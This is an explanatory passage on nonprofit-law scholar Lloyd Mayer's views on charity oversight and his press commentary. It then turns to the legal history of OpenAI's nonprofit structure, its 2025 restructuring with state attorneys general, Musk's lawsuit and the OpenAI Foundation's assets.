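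Some critics object to more active attorneys general. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors philanthropy, complained around 2004 that ideology and politics too often drove attorneys general and that they frequently undermined the institutions they were supposed to protect. Other critics say attorneys general do too little.

In *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2023), Mayer asks who within a state should enforce charities' duties: the attorney general, judges, legislators or private parties. He wrote the essay for a symposium on the American Law Institute's restatement of charity law. Under a draft of that restatement, the attorney general's role does not turn charities into public agencies or their assets into government property, according to The ALI Adviser's *Role of the State Attorneys General*.

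Mayer argues that critics who want to take politics out of enforcement overlook the advantages of political enforcement, and that courts and tight budgets already restrain attorneys general. One advantage, presumably, is that voters can remove an elected attorney general who ignores a scandal. Mayer agrees with the other critics that oversight is light, but he argues that their proposals would burden every charity and that they assume there is much undiscovered wrongdoing without data to support it.

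His second reply is only partly convincing. If hardly anyone investigates charities, we would expect to know of little wrongdoing, whether or not much of it exists. He argues more convincingly that the costs would be certain and the benefits would not.

He does support three modest changes, which could all affect Harlan Street Tutors. If the attorney general investigated the overpriced lease with the founder's son and agreed to drop the case in return for a partial repayment, Mayer would require a state court to approve the settlement. If the attorney general did nothing, he would let a current director bring a derivative suit, which means suing on the charity's behalf to recover what it lost. Most states already allow this. In a charity with voting members, he would also let a significant proportion of them sue, as some states do.

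The third change would let some donors sue to enforce written agreements with charities. If someone gave Harlan Street Tutors $500,000 under a written agreement to teach reading in prisons, and it spent the money on offices, that donor could sue. The donor's children could not, nor could someone who gave $50 or who had only mentioned prisons in conversation.

Mayer's limit on heirs would seem to exclude suits like *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), in which a New York appeals court allowed a donor's widow, acting for his estate, to sue over the hospital's handling of his gift for alcoholism treatment. Enforcement would then fall back on the attorney general. The limit protects charities from descendants who disagree about what a long-dead donor wanted, but many large gifts outlive their donors, and charities may be most tempted to stray from a donor's wishes after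 the donor dies.

In *Limits On State Regulation Of Religious Organizations* (2013), Mayer observes that churches are prone to the same abuses as other nonprofits, from excessive pay to misleading fundraising, but that federal and state law give them unique protection from state regulation. A state that increased its oversight of charities might therefore miss some of the organizations that need it.

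### Data and the three trends

In *The Promises and Perils of Using Big Data to Regulate Nonprofits* (2019), Mayer discussed the possibility that regulators with small staffs could use software to choose which charities to investigate. How well such screening works, like his dispute with the critics, depends on how much wrongdoing there is to find, which is unknown.

In a made-up example, a program screens 300,000 charities, catches 90% of those misusing money and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 1% are misusing money, it correctly flags 2,700 and wrongly flags 14,850, so about five in six investigations are wasted. If 10% are, it correctly flags 27,000 and wrongly flags 13,500, so most investigations find misuse. Nobody can tell which rate is closer to the real one without better data.

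The IRS has at least kept its data on charities' major donors. In November 2026, a federal appeals court upheld charities' duty to report those donors to the agency. *The Buckeye Institute and Donor Disclosure* (Brunson, 2026) recounts how the institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Ohio, had challenged the requirement on First Amendment grounds.

Mayer's most recent work on oversight, *The Future of Nonprofit Regulation in the United States* (2026), came out of a 2024 symposium held by the Urban Institute's Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project, which he advises. He argues that society-wide political trends strongly influence how the country regulates nonprofits, and picks out three: debates over racial justice, partisan division, and major changes in federal tax law.

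The first is visible in the IRS's proposal to revoke the exemptions of colleges that use race in their policies. Around the time of the symposium, lawyers and scholars also described conservative efforts to restrict both services to immigrants and the work of racial justice and environmental groups, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Inconsistent Regulations, Crackdown on Civil Liberties Hinder Nonprofits, Experts Say* (2024). Changes in tax law affect the IRS's leverage, because a charity with smaller tax benefits has less to fear from losing them.

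Rules can also restrain charities that regulators never contact. Schar School's *The Future of Nonprofit Regulation* (2026) reports that only 31% of 501(c)(3) charities lobby or engage in advocacy, though the law permits it, and that a study in the same journal issue found that limited knowledge of the rules was a main barrier. This gives some support to Mayer's worry about burdening all charities to catch a few.

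Partisan division, though, weakens his 2023 defense of political enforcement. An elected attorney general in a polarized state has more to gain from investigating the other side's charities. A court can eventually stop a bad case, but by then the charity may have spent heavily on lawyers and lost donors. Tight budgets don't protect charities any better, because an attorney general who can afford only a few investigations can still choose them for political reasons.

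## How did he become a public commentator, and what has he said about OpenAI?

Mayer has been an editor of a blog on nonprofit law since 2007, and reporters often ask him whether a particular charity is breaking the rules. Searches for "Lloyd Mayer" and "Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer" found no public comment by him on OpenAI.

### The Nonprofit Law Prof Blog

David A. Brennen, then at the University of Georgia, and Darryll K. Jones, then at Stetson University, launched the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog in December 2007. They had already written a casebook on the taxation of charities with two other professors. TaxProf Blog's announcement of the launch listed Mayer as one of five contributing editors. The new blog joined more than fifty others in the Law Professor Blogs Network, where a legal publisher's sponsorship funded modest stipends for editors.

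By September 2011 the blog had fifteen editors, according to Justia's *September 2011 University of Oregon School of Law Top Blawgs* (2011). One was John Colombo, whose idea of a minimum level of donations Mayer adapted the following year. Caron's undated list of the network's blogs, *The Law Professor Blogs Network*, names only Brennen, Jones and Mayer as editors. A post from fall 2026 mentions a "fellow blogger", Christopher Ryan, so other people still write for the blog.

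Many of the posts are short notices to keep specialists up to date. Posts from fall 2026 listed on LexBlog, a site that collects legal blogs, announced a book on how Black churches use bankruptcy and a Tax Policy Center report on Congress's new rules for the charitable deduction. Others reported that a California appeals court had paused an injunction against advertisements by the charity Kars4Kids, and followed a college sports bill that the Senate passed 77 to 22. Some posts offer opinions, including one on the Treasury's proposed rules on discrimination by private schools. LexBlog doesn't show who wrote each post, so it's unclear which of these, if any, are Mayer's.

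Keeping up with these cases and regulations prepares him well to answer reporters' questions, though his years at Caplin & Drysdale probably help at least as much.

### What reporters ask him

On March 30, 2022, the New York Times covered a Minnesota woman who was to repay $120,000 she had raised in the name of Philando Castile, a Black man whom a police officer had killed. Mayer explained that states differ in how they regulate individuals who raise money for others on crowdfunding sites. Five days later, New York Magazine reported that Black Lives Matter's national organization had secretly bought a $6 million house. Mayer said that the details of how the house was managed deserved closer scrutiny. He did not say in either comment that anyone had broken the law. *Lloyd Mayer*, an older University of Notre Dame list of his press appearances, gives the dates of both comments.

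He is blunter about whether an activity is charitable at all. When a nonprofit offered to pay for conservative influencers' security, he said, "This is not feeding the poor," and that the influencers should pay for it themselves. He also dismissed the idea that throwing the party for SantaCon, an annual bar crawl in Santa costumes, was charity. He said the get-out-the-vote events churches hosted with Turning Point, a conservative group, were "obviously" meant to turn out Republican voters.

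He tends to be more careful about money. When a priest moved $17 million meant for missionary work into an investment fund, Mayer saw no "red flags" in the transfers but "a few yellow flags". He said only that an IRS agent would find enough at a charity Donald Trump had backed to want to "do some digging". Anyone can judge whether a bar crawl is charitable from a description, but judging whether money was misused usually requires records that a reporter doesn't have. When public paperwork contains an error, he will say so. He told The Daily Beast that the Grassroots Law Project "did make a mistake" by failing to list two political committees as related organizations.

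He doesn't always side with the critics. After the Black Lives Matter organization disclosed its finances, he said it was doing what a lawyer would advise by being as open and accurate as possible. When ProPublica asked about financial firms' charitable arms that had cut off certain charities, he thought the wisest choice was "probably to rely on the IRS list", because choosing among charities could look partisan. He has criticized groups on both the left and the right, which presumably makes him more useful to reporters.

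Reporters have also asked Mayer to assess evidence. He was one of three experts for a Texas Tribune report on churches that got involved in elections, along with Ellen Aprill, who has written with him on tax exemption and churches, and Sam Brunson, the critic of the campaign intervention ban. According to the headline, 20 churches had violated the law and would probably face no consequences.

### OpenAI and the scholars who commented

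Notre Dame Law School lists dozens of Mayer's press appearances, and none is about OpenAI. He may have discussed the company elsewhere, for example in older posts on the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog, but the available evidence shows only that he comments on nonprofits in general. Other scholars' arguments about OpenAI, including those of his co-authors, are not evidence of his own opinion.

Nearly every step in OpenAI's history gave those scholars a new question of nonprofit law to discuss. The company began in 2015 as a charity, and its founders wrote that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* examines whether statements like this are legally enforceable. The founders' statement appeared in a blog post, which is a weak basis for a legal duty. The charity's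 articles of incorporation are a much firmer basis, because they dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, describes such a purpose as a binding commitment to the public that the law makes hard to abandon.

In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that would go to the charity. A charity may own a business, as Harlan Street Tutors did with its software company. But unlike that company, OpenAI's subsidiary had outside investors, which raised the question of whether their gains would remain secondary to the charity's public purpose.

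On November 17, 2023, the charity's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal power to replace Altman, but in practice it couldn't enforce its decision. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told California's attorney general that the for-profit side had won a dispute that the law and OpenAI's structure required the nonprofit to win.

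The result alone doesn't prove that. Directors may change their minds for good reasons, including the fear that a company without staff can't pursue any mission. Public Citizen also conceded that the board's original motive was unclear. The law professor Benjamin Leff examined whether Microsoft's involvement in the board changes violated nonprofit law, a narrower question from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early donor, filed in February 2024. Fan and Nguyen proposed amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board, but its members would be just as exposed to a staff revolt as OpenAI's directors were.

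### Selling control of a charity

In the fall of 2024, news broke that OpenAI wanted to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Fortune (2024) explained that in such a conversion, the for-profit must usually pay fair market value. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value" for its stake. On December 6, a California deputy attorney general wrote to ask how OpenAI planned to transfer its assets and what they were worth. The Markup (2025) reported that the letter cited the clauses that make those assets "irrevocably dedicated" to the charitable purpose.

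Later that month, OpenAI announced its plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the technology and receive tens of billions of dollars for charitable work. OpenAI said this would create "the world's best-equipped nonprofit".

A charity can sell its assets for a fair price and still abandon its purpose. If Harlan Street Tutors sold its reading school to a company for its full value and spent the proceeds on a hospital, it would lose no money, but nobody would be using that money to teach adults to read. Chan Loui and Horwitz raised this kind of objection in February 2025 in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, arguing that a charity may abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances and that OpenAI faced none. OpenAI's nonprofit would also need to receive a fair price, be independent of the company, and keep its purpose of ensuring that artificial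 general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) benefits humanity.

This is a better argument than one about price alone, because OpenAI's charity was supposed to influence how a technology is built, and a rich grantmaker with no say over the company would have been much less able to do so.

OpenAI changed course on May 5, 2025, deciding that its nonprofit would keep control, according to O'Brien and Beaty's *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (2025). The legal question then became who would make sure the control was real. "When you get nonprofits and for-profits acting together, you need oversight," Jill Horwitz, a UCLA law professor, said in Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025). Horwitz, who had studied nonprofit hospitals that merged with for-profit ones, thought the organization should pay for its own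 oversight. In the same report, Aprill said that even with the right rules, "it comes down to the board doing its duty".

The two answers are compatible, but Aprill's depends on directors who can refuse a great deal of money, while Horwitz's depends on outsiders who can find out when the directors have failed.

### What the attorneys general accepted

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, agreed not to object to a revised plan under which the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The foundation also received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

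The two officials obtained 20 concessions first. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, identifies the most important as the requirement that the company's directors put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests when making safety and security decisions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to weigh the two. If a new model seemed dangerous but profitable, OpenAI's directors could not use the profit to justify releasing it. On other matters, such as pricing, they would presumably weigh the mission against shareholders' interests as usual.

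Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement, though still contrary to the charity's mission. Experts and advocates who spoke to CalMatters were more worried, saying that the foundation's control was nominal and that the company could end up making the decisions in numerous ways. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported a similar concern about shared leadership and the foundation's financial dependence on the company. Taylor presented that dependence as a strength, since the foundation gains when the company succeeds. But it also gives the foundation's directors a reason to hesitate before slowing the company down.

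In his lawsuit, Musk argued that he had given money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain charitable and enrich nobody, and that OpenAI had breached the resulting trust. The court rejected many of his claims early but let this one go forward. On 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, Chan Loui said that the court's analysis became "somewhat confusing" to someone who knows nonprofit law. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Because the case ended on timing, it didn't settle whether OpenAI had breached a trust. Mayer had written in 2023 about when donors should be able to sue charities, but no known statement by him addresses Musk's case.

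### The largest charity in the country

The New York Times reported on December 1, 2026 that the foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion in assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the article. The figure, from the end of 2025, consists of $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If those holdings fell by 10%, the foundation would lose $16.7 billion, more than most large charities will ever own. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition wants the foundation to diversify for this reason.

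The foundation has spent little of this wealth so far. In 2025, it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The 2025 figure should be read with caution, since the restructuring happened only that October and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash.

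Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, though its new name may suggest a private foundation. Two stricter tax rules for private foundations therefore don't apply to it. The first generally requires them to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion could be more than $8 billion. The second usually limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock.
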